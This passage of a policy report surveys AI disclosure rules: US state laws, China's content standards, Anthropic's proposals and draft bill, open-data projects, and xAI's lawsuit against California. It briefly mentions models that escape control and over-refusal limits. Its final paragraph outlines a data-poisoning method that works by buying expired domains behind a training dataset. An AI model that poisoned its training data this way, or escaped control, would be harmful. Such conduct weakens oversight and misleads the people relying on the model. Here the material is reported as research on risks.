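Illinois adopted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, which takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

California and New York both considered requiring audits. An analysis by the California Assembly describes a draft of SB 53 that would have required outside auditors to check each year whether developers were following their own safety policies. The requirement would have started in 2030, to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a yearly audit with a published summary, but the amended New York law does not require one.

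Audits could check published promises that the public cannot verify. For example, only someone with access to a company's computers can tell whether it guards its model weights as promised. But Illinois has given auditors two years less to prepare than California's draft did, and few people outside the companies are qualified to examine the leading models. An auditor who only checks whether a company follows its own policy will also have little to report if the policy promises little.

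### Content control in China

China's main rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, a year before the EU's AI Act became law. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company that uses a model only for research is exempt. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials can require the company to explain the sources, size and types of its training data, how workers labelled the data, and how the algorithm works, but they must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential.

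A technical standard issued in February 2024 details the checks. Staff must examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data and find at least 96 percent of them acceptable. The company must also prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them in testing. To prevent the model from refusing everything, the company must also test it on questions it should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of those.

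The standard lists 31 kinds of unacceptable content. They include discrimination, breaches of copyright and invasions of privacy, but the list begins with material that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system. A company could therefore have to show that its model won't discuss a banned political subject, which a regulator in California would have no reason to ask for.

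In China, the public gets a list of registered services and the companies that run them. The list had 302 entries by the end of 2024. A novelist can use it to check that a chatbot is legal, but not to find out whether the developer trained the chatbot on her books, even though the regulator can demand details of the developer's data sources. The government's safety framework of September 2025 also addresses severe risks, including loss of control, but it is voluntary.

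### The US federal government

Since 2025, US federal policy has mostly been to remove rules on AI developers. In January 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate regulatory barriers to AI. The National Law Review notes that in December, days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, he signed another order aimed at state AI laws. It set up a group of government lawyers to challenge such laws in court and told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and all three states have gone ahead with their laws.

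Trump's position shifted somewhat in autumn 2026. In September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", but in October he announced a federal task force on AI led by the director of national intelligence. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reports that in November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Trump might accept a disclosure law if he regarded it as a modest guardrail, but he probably would not accept one that let officials block a model.

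Congress has not passed a general law on the most advanced models. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require much more than the state laws. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme. Officials could demand a model's code, training data and weights, and a developer that did not comply could not release the model. In October 2026, according to The Next Web, safety advocates said a draft that Anthropic was circulating was weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

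Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, so the Congress that meets in January 2027 may be more willing to regulate. Any bill would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. New York has prepared for a federal law by letting its regulator accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's, according to Davis Polk.

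## Firms that call for disclosure

Some companies have asked for disclosure laws that they would have to obey. They include developers of closed models, which customers can use but not download. Some developers of open models go further and release their data and code. Deployers and investors want facts about the products they buy or finance.

### What developers of closed models offer to disclose

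In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared, AI21 Labs, Cohere and OpenAI published joint recommendations for companies that offer language models. They recommended that developers publish usage guidelines, document known weaknesses, and share what they had learned about safety and misuse. They also recommended holding contractors to clear standards for treating data workers, such as letting labellers turn down tasks, though a developer could do this without publishing anything. The three companies did not propose a law or an outside check.

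A year later, Anthropic (2023) recommended in comments to a US government agency that companies be legally required to disclose how they evaluate their AI systems and what they find. It did not insist on publication where that would compromise intellectual property or confidential information.

By 2025 Anthropic wanted the disclosures to be public. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, published that July, proposed rules for only the largest developers. It warned against rigid government standards because methods of testing models go out of date within months. Each developer would publish what Anthropic called a Secure Development Framework, which is much like a safety framework. According to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*, the framework would cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, and harm from models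 that act against their developer's intentions.

A year later, Anthropic thought disclosure was not enough. Anthropic (2026) still valued disclosure as a record of what a developer's models can do and how it manages the risks, but also wanted independent evaluation and a government power to block dangerous models. Quartz (2026) reported that the proposed rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. This compute threshold is a tenth of California's, but the financial test would still exempt most companies.

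In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for every leading developer to let outside evaluators work inside the company, as Anthropic was planning to do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic's reports already ran to hundreds of pages, but Amodei admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) singled out this passage in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

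Sam Altman made a much vaguer promise the same month. Ritchie quotes him as saying that OpenAI wanted to "overcommunicate and be extremely transparent" so that people could understand where the technology stood. The remark does not commit OpenAI to disclosing anything specific by a set date.

| Date | Source of the proposal | What developers would disclose | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | AI21 Labs, Cohere and OpenAI | Usage guidelines, known weaknesses, lessons about misuse | The public |
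| July 2025 | Anthropic | Safety framework, system cards | The public |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | The same, with summaries of tests and regular reports on overall risk | The public |
| September 2026 | Amodei | Safety practices, incidents, training processes | Evaluators inside the company |
| September 2026 | Altman | The state of the technology, in general terms | The public |

None of these lists includes the contents of the training data or the compute used for each model. Leaving out training data makes sense if the purpose is to prevent catastrophes, since a list of novels would not show whether a model can help make a weapon. Leaving it out also protects developers from copyright claims.

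Safety is a less convincing reason for leaving out compute. Amodei's main worry is that AI has been improving drastically faster since the summer of 2026, mostly because AI now helps build its successors. Outsiders can't properly check this without the per-model compute figures that Ritchie wants published. Developers would have to know those figures anyway under Anthropic's proposed threshold.

### Safety, a common rule and avoiding stricter law

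Anthropic says it wants these rules for safety reasons, and it has backed this with some demanding steps. It offered outside evaluators access similar to that of its own employees before any law required it. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), it had begun working with them by November. This suggests that Anthropic wanted more than good publicity, which it could have sought by publishing another report.

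Amodei also describes how commercial pressure can spread good practice. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates have done this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. This gives Anthropic a reason to disclose more than its rivals, because candidates can only choose it for practices they know about. His evidence is his own recruiting experience, and he gives no figures.

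A law would be more reliable than competition for staff at getting developers to disclose. A developer that delays a release by three weeks to finish its safety report loses three weeks of sales, while a rival that releases first and publishes its report later, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, does not. If the law requires both to publish the report on the day of release, neither gains by skipping it.

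Such a law also requires little change from a company that already does what it mandates. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, it said that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other leading developers already followed. Anthropic benefited because its rivals could no longer drop those practices. A developer's support is therefore weak evidence that a law will reveal anything new, though this does not make the law bad.

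Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, suspected Amodei's motives for another reason. He agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Rules that slow everyone down could preserve its lead. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's essay, although Musk's company xAI was already challenging California's training-data law in court.

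The suspicion that Anthropic wanted to avoid stricter law grew in October, when Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The draft, last edited on 29 September, set thresholds of 10²⁵ FLOP and $500 million in revenue, according to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026). Independent evaluators would check developers' models and report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Developers could pay these evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

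The critics' main complaint about disclosure was that nobody would set standards for the evaluators. Hashim reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that evaluators could certify themselves, and quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who expected them to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. This could leave officials poorly informed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, argued in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

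The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including those of California, New York and Illinois. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would do much the same. But Hashim found Anthropic's version more rigid, because the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. If the disclosures proved inadequate, only Congress could strengthen them. He did think the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, models that escape control and the automation of AI research.

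Most of the anger was about the power to block a model. The government would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, objected that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

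Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the company wanted Congress to override state safety laws only in return for a very strong federal standard. He thought national rules made sense for publishing test results and reporting incidents, and said some members of Congress would not support a bill that left every state free to regulate. The risk thresholds came from California law. He promised to rewrite the part on state laws so that states could, for example, set standards for evaluators.

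According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), Amodei said in December that he had not read the draft and that his staff had gone further than intended. Some congressional offices had asked for the text. Their requests explain why the draft exists, but not why the company's staff thought its terms acceptable.

A wish for a common rule best explains Anthropic's record. The company endorsed SB 53, called for rivals to admit evaluators and preferred one national standard. A company that only wanted to avoid regulation would hardly have proposed a power to block models. But the draft made that power hard to use, and Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, concluded that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than weak enforcement against everyone.

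### Releasing the data and the code

Developers of open models often regard a system card as a poor substitute for the material it describes. If a developer releases its training data and code, outsiders can examine the data and don't have to trust a summary.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that began as an online community in 2020, has based much of its work on this idea. For its Pythia models, released in 2023, it published the training data, the order in which the data was used, and 154 saved versions of each model from different points in training. A researcher can find a sentence that a Pythia model repeats word for word, look up when it appeared in training, and test whether earlier versions of the model could already repeat it, which no published summary of the data would allow.

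In 2022 Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow started BigCode, a project to train models that write code. Its dataset was open, and programmers could enter their user name in a search tool to see whether it contained their code, then ask BigCode to remove that code from future versions. Novelists have asked for something similar, but the tool was easier to build for code because BigCode took the programs from a website that lists them under their owners' names.

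Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in openness, since it earns money from companies that use its site to store and run models. But BigCode scored 85 in the 2024 transparency index, the highest score that year, which suggests that its openness was more than marketing.

Open data can expose whoever releases it to legal trouble. EleutherAI's first large dataset, the Pile, included Books3, and the Pile's description of where those books came from helped the authors who sued Meta. In 2025 EleutherAI complained that copyright lawsuits had made companies more secretive but had not much changed what data they collected. It released a new dataset of about 8 terabytes of text, all openly licensed or out of copyright. Models trained on it performed about as well as Meta's early models of similar size. This shows that openness and respect for copyright are compatible, but not that a leading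 model can be built this way.

Most models called "open" come without any of this. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. It requires the trained parameters, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer does not have to release the data, but must describe all of it and explain where to get whatever is available.

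Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the data information the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for. Mozilla prints the initiative's older ten-point definition for software beside this finding, but that definition doesn't mention training data, so the finding makes sense only under the 2024 definition.

It also depends on which releases Mozilla counted as notable. The same report praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing a model with its weights, data and training code, so that model was presumably not among the sixteen. Developers can therefore meet the data requirement, but those behind the best-known open models don't. Those models are also widely used. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that handled the most text on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to different models, had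 downloadable weights.

The 2025 index shows the same divide among developers of open models. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. A company can publish a model's weights to win users without disclosing how it made the model.

Mozilla campaigns for open technology and argues that open models have nearly caught up with closed ones. Its finding about data is more credible because it counts against the models Mozilla promotes. Even if developers released all their data and code, they would not meet some other demands. Climate groups still could not work out a developer's total electricity use, and data workers would not learn what it paid its contractors.

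### What a bank or hospital needs to know

A deployer can face legal penalties for using a model badly, so it wants information about its own use of the model. For example, a hospital might want a model to draft discharge letters. In the United States, it may not send patient records to an outside company until that company has signed a contract promising to protect them, limit how it uses them and report any breach. The hospital needs to know where the developer stores the records, how long it keeps them, whether it trains on them, and which other companies handle them.

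The hospital also needs to know whether the letters are accurate. A model's score on a medical exam doesn't help much, because a model that answers drug questions correctly can still copy the wrong dose from a patient's notes. The developer can disclose known weaknesses, but the hospital has to test the model on its own records. The hospital also needs notice when the developer changes the model, because the earlier test results may no longer apply.

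Banks have long faced a similar problem with financial software. In 2011 US banking supervisors told banks to get evidence from suppliers about how a model worked, how the supplier had tested it and what its limits were. The supervisors accepted that a supplier might not reveal its code, and said the bank should then rely more on its own tests, such as changing the inputs and watching the results.

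EU law gives banks stronger contractual rights. Since January 2025, a bank's contracts with technology suppliers have had to specify where the supplier will process data. If the supplier supports a critical or important function, the contract must also let the bank and its supervisors inspect and audit the supplier, a right the public does not have against foundation model developers.

Sometimes no disclosure by the developer would give a firm all the information it needs. When US lenders refuse an applicant, they must give specific reasons or tell the applicant they can ask for them. A bank that lets a foundation model decide on loans therefore needs to establish why the model refused a particular applicant, which even the developer may be unable to explain. The bank could instead use the model to summarise applications and leave the decision to staff or a simpler system.

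Developers of closed models have made some of these checks easier. Mozilla lists security audits, terms for US health data and agreements not to retain customers' data among the features that closed suppliers offer as standard. Customers can usually read the detailed audit report only after agreeing to keep it confidential. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 26 percent named security, privacy or compliance as a challenge in using open models, and 17 percent named poor documentation or learning resources. Developers who had given up on open models were no more likely to name compliance than those still using them, so compliance probably was not why most of them gave up.

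Contracts can also remove a customer's reason to ask for disclosure. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and IBM have promised to defend business customers against some copyright claims over their models' output. A bank with this protection has much less need to know which books the developer copied, though the writers of those books still want to know. Small deployers, such as village clinics, usually have to accept standard terms because they can't negotiate with Google as a national bank can, so they gain more from the EU's rule that developers must give documentation to every deployer.

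### Scores by type of business

Developers whose business customers demand information might also publish more. The 2025 index seems to support this. Wan and colleagues classed four of its 13 companies as focused on enterprises (businesses and other organisations), and three of these four took the top three places.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise-focused | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Amazon | 68 |
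| All others | The remaining nine | 29 |
| Frontier Model Forum members | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, Meta | 38 |

Four companies are too few to establish the cause. IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66. These three may disclose more because they compete less directly with the largest developers and have fewer valuable secrets. Amazon, the only one of the four in the Frontier Model Forum, scored 39, slightly less than Google. All four also wrote their own reports for the index, which tends to raise scores, but that can't be the whole explanation because Google, Meta and OpenAI did the same and averaged 36.

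Earlier editions are also evidence against a simple link between business customers and disclosure. In 2023, AI21 Labs scored 25 and Amazon scored 12, although both already sold mainly to businesses. Their customers may have been getting the information privately, which public scores would not show. AI21 Labs gained most of its points when the index's organisers started asking companies for reports.

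Wan and colleagues offer a different explanation for why the five Forum members came in the middle of the ranking. They suggest that these large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have no strong incentive to be very open. The five took fourth to seventh place and ninth, with DeepSeek eighth. Five companies drawn at random from 13 would fall within six neighbouring places only about 3 percent of the time. That figure somewhat overstates the strength of the pattern, because Wan and colleagues noticed it after seeing the scores.

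The members' scores have also moved closer together. In 2023 the same five included both the highest scorer, Meta, and the lowest, Amazon, which were 42 points apart. By 2025 the highest and lowest of the five were 15 points apart. Amazon was well above last place and Meta no longer led, as one would expect if the explanation is right.

Their position in the middle, however, depends a lot on which other companies the index included. Among the nine companies that also took part in 2024, the five members ranked fourth to eighth, with only Mistral below them. The newcomers xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each, which moved the members closer to the middle of the full ranking.

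The members may also be copying one another. Anthropic disclosed everything that OpenAI did on all but two indicators, and Amazon's disclosures closely resembled Google's. Companies that copy their closest rivals would end up with similar scores even if none of them cared about its rank, so the index is not enough to tell copying from a shared fear of embarrassment.

### Shareholder resolutions

Investors want to know about risks that could reduce the value of their shares, including risks from training data. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled a lawsuit by authors for $1.5 billion. To judge such a risk, an investor needs to know whether the company used pirated books and how much it might have to pay, but doesn't need a list of every book.

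Shareholders in listed US companies can propose resolutions for a vote at the annual meeting. Several have asked for reports on AI:

| Company and date | Report requested | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | Risks from AI-generated misinformation | 21% |
| Apple, February 2024 | Use of AI in the business, and ethical guidelines | 37.5% |
| Meta, May 2024 | Risks from AI-generated misinformation | About 17% |
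| Microsoft, December 2024 | Risks from improper use of outside data in AI | 36% |

The resolution at Apple came from an investment fund of the AFL-CIO, the main US federation of trade unions, which was also concerned about workers. Apple asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, to let it leave the resolution off the ballot, and the SEC refused. The board then told shareholders that the report would be too broad, could reveal strategic plans to competitors, and was premature while the field was still developing. Developers give much the same reasons for withholding training compute figures.

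Microsoft's board opposed both resolutions, arguing mainly that the company's existing policies and reports already covered the subject. The second came from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, so unions and the left are not the only ones demanding disclosure about data. More than a third of the votes is a lot for a resolution that the board opposes, but it did not legally oblige Microsoft to act. Such resolutions are usually advisory even if they pass.

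The result at Meta understates support for the resolution among its other investors. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, controlled about 61 percent of the votes through special shares. If he voted against the resolution, as the board recommended, at least two-fifths of the other votes cast were in favour.

Resolutions have since become easier for companies to avoid. In November 2025 the SEC said that for the coming season its staff would stop reviewing most companies' reasons for leaving resolutions off the ballot. A company could therefore exclude a resolution without first persuading the regulator, though shareholders could still sue.

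Investors in a private company have to negotiate for information, and they can get it without it becoming public. If Anthropic sells shares to the public, as it was preparing to do in September 2026, US law will require it to publish its accounts and the main risks to its business. Those risks could include a large copyright claim, but an author would still not be able to check whether a particular book was used in training.

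## Where the demands conflict

People who ask for disclosure often disagree about who should receive a given fact, and developers may not want to disclose it at all. The table shows the main positions on five kinds of information.

| Information | Who wants it public | Who wants it kept to officials | Who opposes or resists disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Creators, publishers and many researchers | A House of Lords committee, for some details | xAI; for exact contents, the Computer & Communications Industry Association |
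| Training compute | Our World in Data's writers | EU legislators | Google; OpenAI, for GPT-4 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | PauseAI UK; Anthropic, in summary | California's legislators, for risks from models used inside a company | a16z, where rules differ between states |
| Working conditions | SOMO; the Partnership on AI | No prominent group | Amazon, Google and Meta, which refused to name their contractors |
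| Incidents | AI executives who wanted details of the attack on Hugging Face | California's legislators, apart from anonymous totals | Companies that want to investigate before they report |

### xAI's claims against California

The dispute over training data has gone furthest. On 29 December 2025, three days before California's AB 2013 began to require public summaries of training data, Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In January xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped California from enforcing the law while the case continued. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that the law takes xAI's property without payment, compels the company to speak, and is too vague to follow.

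The property claim rests on the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In a 1984 case about a pesticide maker's data, the Supreme Court decided that trade secrets can count as property. xAI says its secrets include the sources and size of its datasets and its methods of cleaning them. In its example about legal data, many developers would use court websites, but one that also used a less obvious source, such as the legal website Justia, might get a better model. A rival that saw Justia on a published list could collect the same pages.

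xAI also objects to the timing. It started building models in 2023, legislators introduced the bill in January 2024, and the law covers models released since January 2022. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, agreed that this could strengthen the property claim, because courts ask whether a company could reasonably have expected its information to stay confidential.

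The speech claim relies on the First Amendment, which protects people and companies from being forced to speak as well as from censorship. xAI argues that California favours some purposes over others, because the law exempts certain security, aviation and defence systems. Legislators hoped disclosure would help to "identify and mitigate biases", and the company infers from this that the state wants to influence the output of xAI's Grok models. The company also says that customers judge a model by how well it works, and that only competitors have the expertise to use details of its data.

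xAI complains that the law is too vague because it never defines "dataset" and leaves unclear whether a "high-level summary" means 100 words or 100 pages. This complaint is in tension with its property claim, because if a very general summary is enough, xAI can obey the law without revealing a secret. The company has already posted a broad summary that it says reveals none. OpenAI and Anthropic have posted summaries too. Sokhansanj points out that if California accepts theirs, xAI would probably have to show why complying would burden it more than it burdened them.

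### Three tests for compelled speech

The speech claim matters most for other laws. Its outcome depends largely on which of three tests the courts apply.

| Test | When courts use it | What the state needs |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial information about a product or service | A duty reasonably related to a substantial public interest, and not unjustified or unduly burdensome |
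| Intermediate scrutiny | Other commercial speech | A law that directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Most other speech that the state regulates by its content | A compelling interest and a law tightly fitted to it |

The easiest test for a state to pass is named after Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. In 1985 the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require that warning, reasoning that a business has little constitutional interest in withholding plain facts about its services. In 2018 the Court refused to apply the test to a California law that made pregnancy centres opposed to abortion tell clients where to get an abortion, because the subject is controversial.

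xAI wants strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. California wants *Zauderer*. Its lawyers called the summaries "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), because the facts help consumers choose between models.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026, but he did not apply the *Zauderer* test that California wanted. He thought the case too far from misleading advertising for that test and applied intermediate scrutiny instead, according to an extract from his order published by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. He still found that xAI was unlikely to win on its speech claim. He wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information.

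On property, Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but said xAI had not identified any specifically enough, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". Having to describe a secret in enough detail to protect it is a real difficulty for a company in xAI's position, but courts can take such evidence under seal.

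MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports that Bernal refused the injunction but also wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing". An injunction requires more than a possibility. xAI appealed that month to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states.

### The supporting briefs and the November hearing

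In July the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which usually defends free speech against governments, was one of several groups that filed briefs supporting California in the appeals court. In *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the institute argues that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that give people accurate information about commercial products. It sided with California only on the speech claim, not on the claim that the law takes property.

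Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) led a coalition of 29 organisations and scholars in a legal brief. The members, who want quite different things from disclosure, include Encode and the Secure AI Project, which sponsored California's safety law, as well as TechEquity, the National Association of Voice Actors, privacy and child-protection groups, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. They could agree on the brief because a ruling against California might threaten all their demands.

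The coalition compares the summaries to ingredient labels. A food company might prefer not to mention saturated fat, but the law requires it to. xAI's lawyers had also compared training data to ingredients at the February hearing, while arguing about trade secrets. The comparison helps California's case, since a label lists what is in a biscuit without giving the recipe. But US manufacturers can also write "natural flavours" on a label without naming them, and a summary that says "public internet data" gives readers about as little detail.

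xAI's most useful precedent is a 2024 ruling in favour of X, Musk's social media company. The Ninth Circuit objected to a California law that required platforms to report how they handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation, because the answers would reveal the company's opinions on disputed subjects. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology replied that a description of data sources reveals no such opinions. On bias, the coalition gave the example of a traffic model trained only on weekdays, which would predict weekend traffic badly whatever its developer's politics. The reply is convincing for sources and sizes. It is a little weaker for the requirement to explain how the data serves the system's purpose, which calls for some judgement.

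AI researchers, the Center for AI and Digital Policy and the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence jointly filed another brief. They argued that nobody can properly assess a model without basic information about its training data, because secrecy can hide personal information, illegal material or test answers, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026).

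The appeals court heard the case on 18 November. xAI had argued in writing that rivals could learn what to collect from even a partial account of its sources. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, Popular AI reports. The question is hard for California because the law requires a summary to cover twelve topics but does not limit it to them. If the state can demand more detail whenever it likes, xAI has more reason to fear for its secrets.

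The court had not published a decision by 28 November. It is deciding only whether to grant a temporary order, and Bernal has paused the main case until it rules. Developers must keep publishing their summaries in the meantime.

### What the climate ruling suggests

Nine days before the hearing, a three-judge panel of the same court ruled on California's climate disclosure laws, according to *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026). The panel let the state require large companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. It blocked the requirement to report suppliers' emissions and a separate one to report financial risks from climate change. A developer that rents its computers may therefore never have to report under the state's law most of the emissions from its models.

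According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the panel treated disclosure of a company's own emissions as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. It applied strict scrutiny to disclosure of suppliers' emissions, because they concern other companies' conduct, and to the risk reports, because they require predictions and value judgements about a disputed subject. This too was a ruling on a temporary order, and a lower court must still decide whether the surviving part of the emissions law can stand without the rest.

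If the judges in xAI's case reason the same way, AB 2013 has a good chance of surviving, because a developer that names its data sources is reporting facts about its own past conduct. Some other demands look more vulnerable. A state that required developers to publish what their contractors pay data workers would be making them report on other companies, as California did with suppliers' emissions. Published assessments of catastrophic risk involve predictions, so a developer might compare parts of California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act to the climate-risk reports. A requirement to publish the results of completed tests would be easier to defend.

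Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger those laws and a similar one in Illinois. A ruling that disclosure takes property, or that AB 2013 is too vague, would probably do less damage to other laws. SB 53, for example, lets companies remove trade secrets from what they publish. Even if California wins, companies could challenge other disclosure laws more easily if the court confirms intermediate scrutiny. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Transformer that xAI's chances were "probably pretty low", but that a defeat for California would rule out a whole approach to regulation.

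### Disclosures that become evidence

Developers have another reason to keep quiet about training data, because copyright owners can use what developers publish against them in court. In the largest example so far, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three writers sued in August 2024, relying partly on Anthropic's acknowledgement that it had trained on the Pile, which included Books3. During the case, their lawyers learned that Anthropic had also downloaded at least seven million pirated copies of books from two online libraries.

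In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, but that Anthropic could not rely on fair use to build a permanent library of pirated copies. He let the writers represent other owners whose books came from the two pirate libraries. He left out Books3, partly because its files were harder to match to particular works. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books.

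A developer's lawyer could conclude from this that disclosure increases legal risk. Anthropic named one dataset, which helped the writers begin a lawsuit that uncovered much more. Good records also helped the owners of the books, since Alsup could include only works that someone could identify.

But Anthropic had to pay because of the piracy. Alsup found no fault with its scanning of books it had bought. At least under this ruling, a developer that obtained its data lawfully would have much less to fear from publishing a list of it. This is a good argument for making disclosure compulsory, because under a voluntary system the developers with the most to hide will stay silent while more open ones attract the lawsuits.

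Builders of open datasets are the most exposed to lawsuits and criticism. LAION, a German non-profit, publishes links to billions of captioned pictures, which companies have used to train image generators. A photographer found his picture in the collection and sued LAION. A Hamburg court rejected his claim in September 2024 because LAION had copied the picture for scientific research, a defence that a company selling a model might not have. In 2023 Stanford researchers also found links to images of child sexual abuse in LAION's data, and LAION withdrew the data until it had removed the links. Outsiders could find them only because the data was open. Companies that keep their datasets secret avoid such embarrassment even if their data contains just as much harmful material.

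Legislators could encourage openness by protecting developers from lawsuits over what they disclose, but rightsholders want disclosure largely so that they can sue or negotiate. The US TRAIN Act would instead make withholding information risky too, by presuming that developers who don't disclose have copied the work. India's proposed royalty scheme would avoid this conflict, since a developer that paid the royalty would have less reason to hide what it used.

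### Copyright owners and privacy

A novelist wants developers to keep a complete record of what they collected, while someone who once wrote about an illness on a forum may want them to erase that post. If a developer publishes the dataset, people can copy it, and the post may keep circulating long after the forum has deleted it.

A court has already had to choose between copyright owners' need for evidence and users' privacy. In May 2025, a judge hearing copyright claims by *The New York Times* and others ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because they might contain copied articles. OpenAI objected that users had asked it to delete some of them. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September, and the court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. These were records of use, not training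 data, but disclosing training data raises much the same conflict.

Developers can reduce the conflict by naming publishers' websites on a public list and answering individuals' requests privately. But they would then have to check who was asking, which means collecting more personal data.

### Publication and security

Published details about training data can help both people who want to protect a model and people who want to attack it. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) argues that removing certain material from the training data is probably the best safeguard against someone using a model to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Outsiders can't tell whether a developer has done this unless it discloses something about the data. But if the developer published the titles of the papers it removed, it would show people who want to make these weapons which papers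 to read.

A list of websites carries a different risk. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker could have tampered with 0.01 percent of one of LAION's datasets, or 40,000 of its 400 million pictures, for about $60. The dataset consisted of links, and some of the domains had expired. Anyone who bought those domains could have replaced the pictures before the next developer downloaded them.

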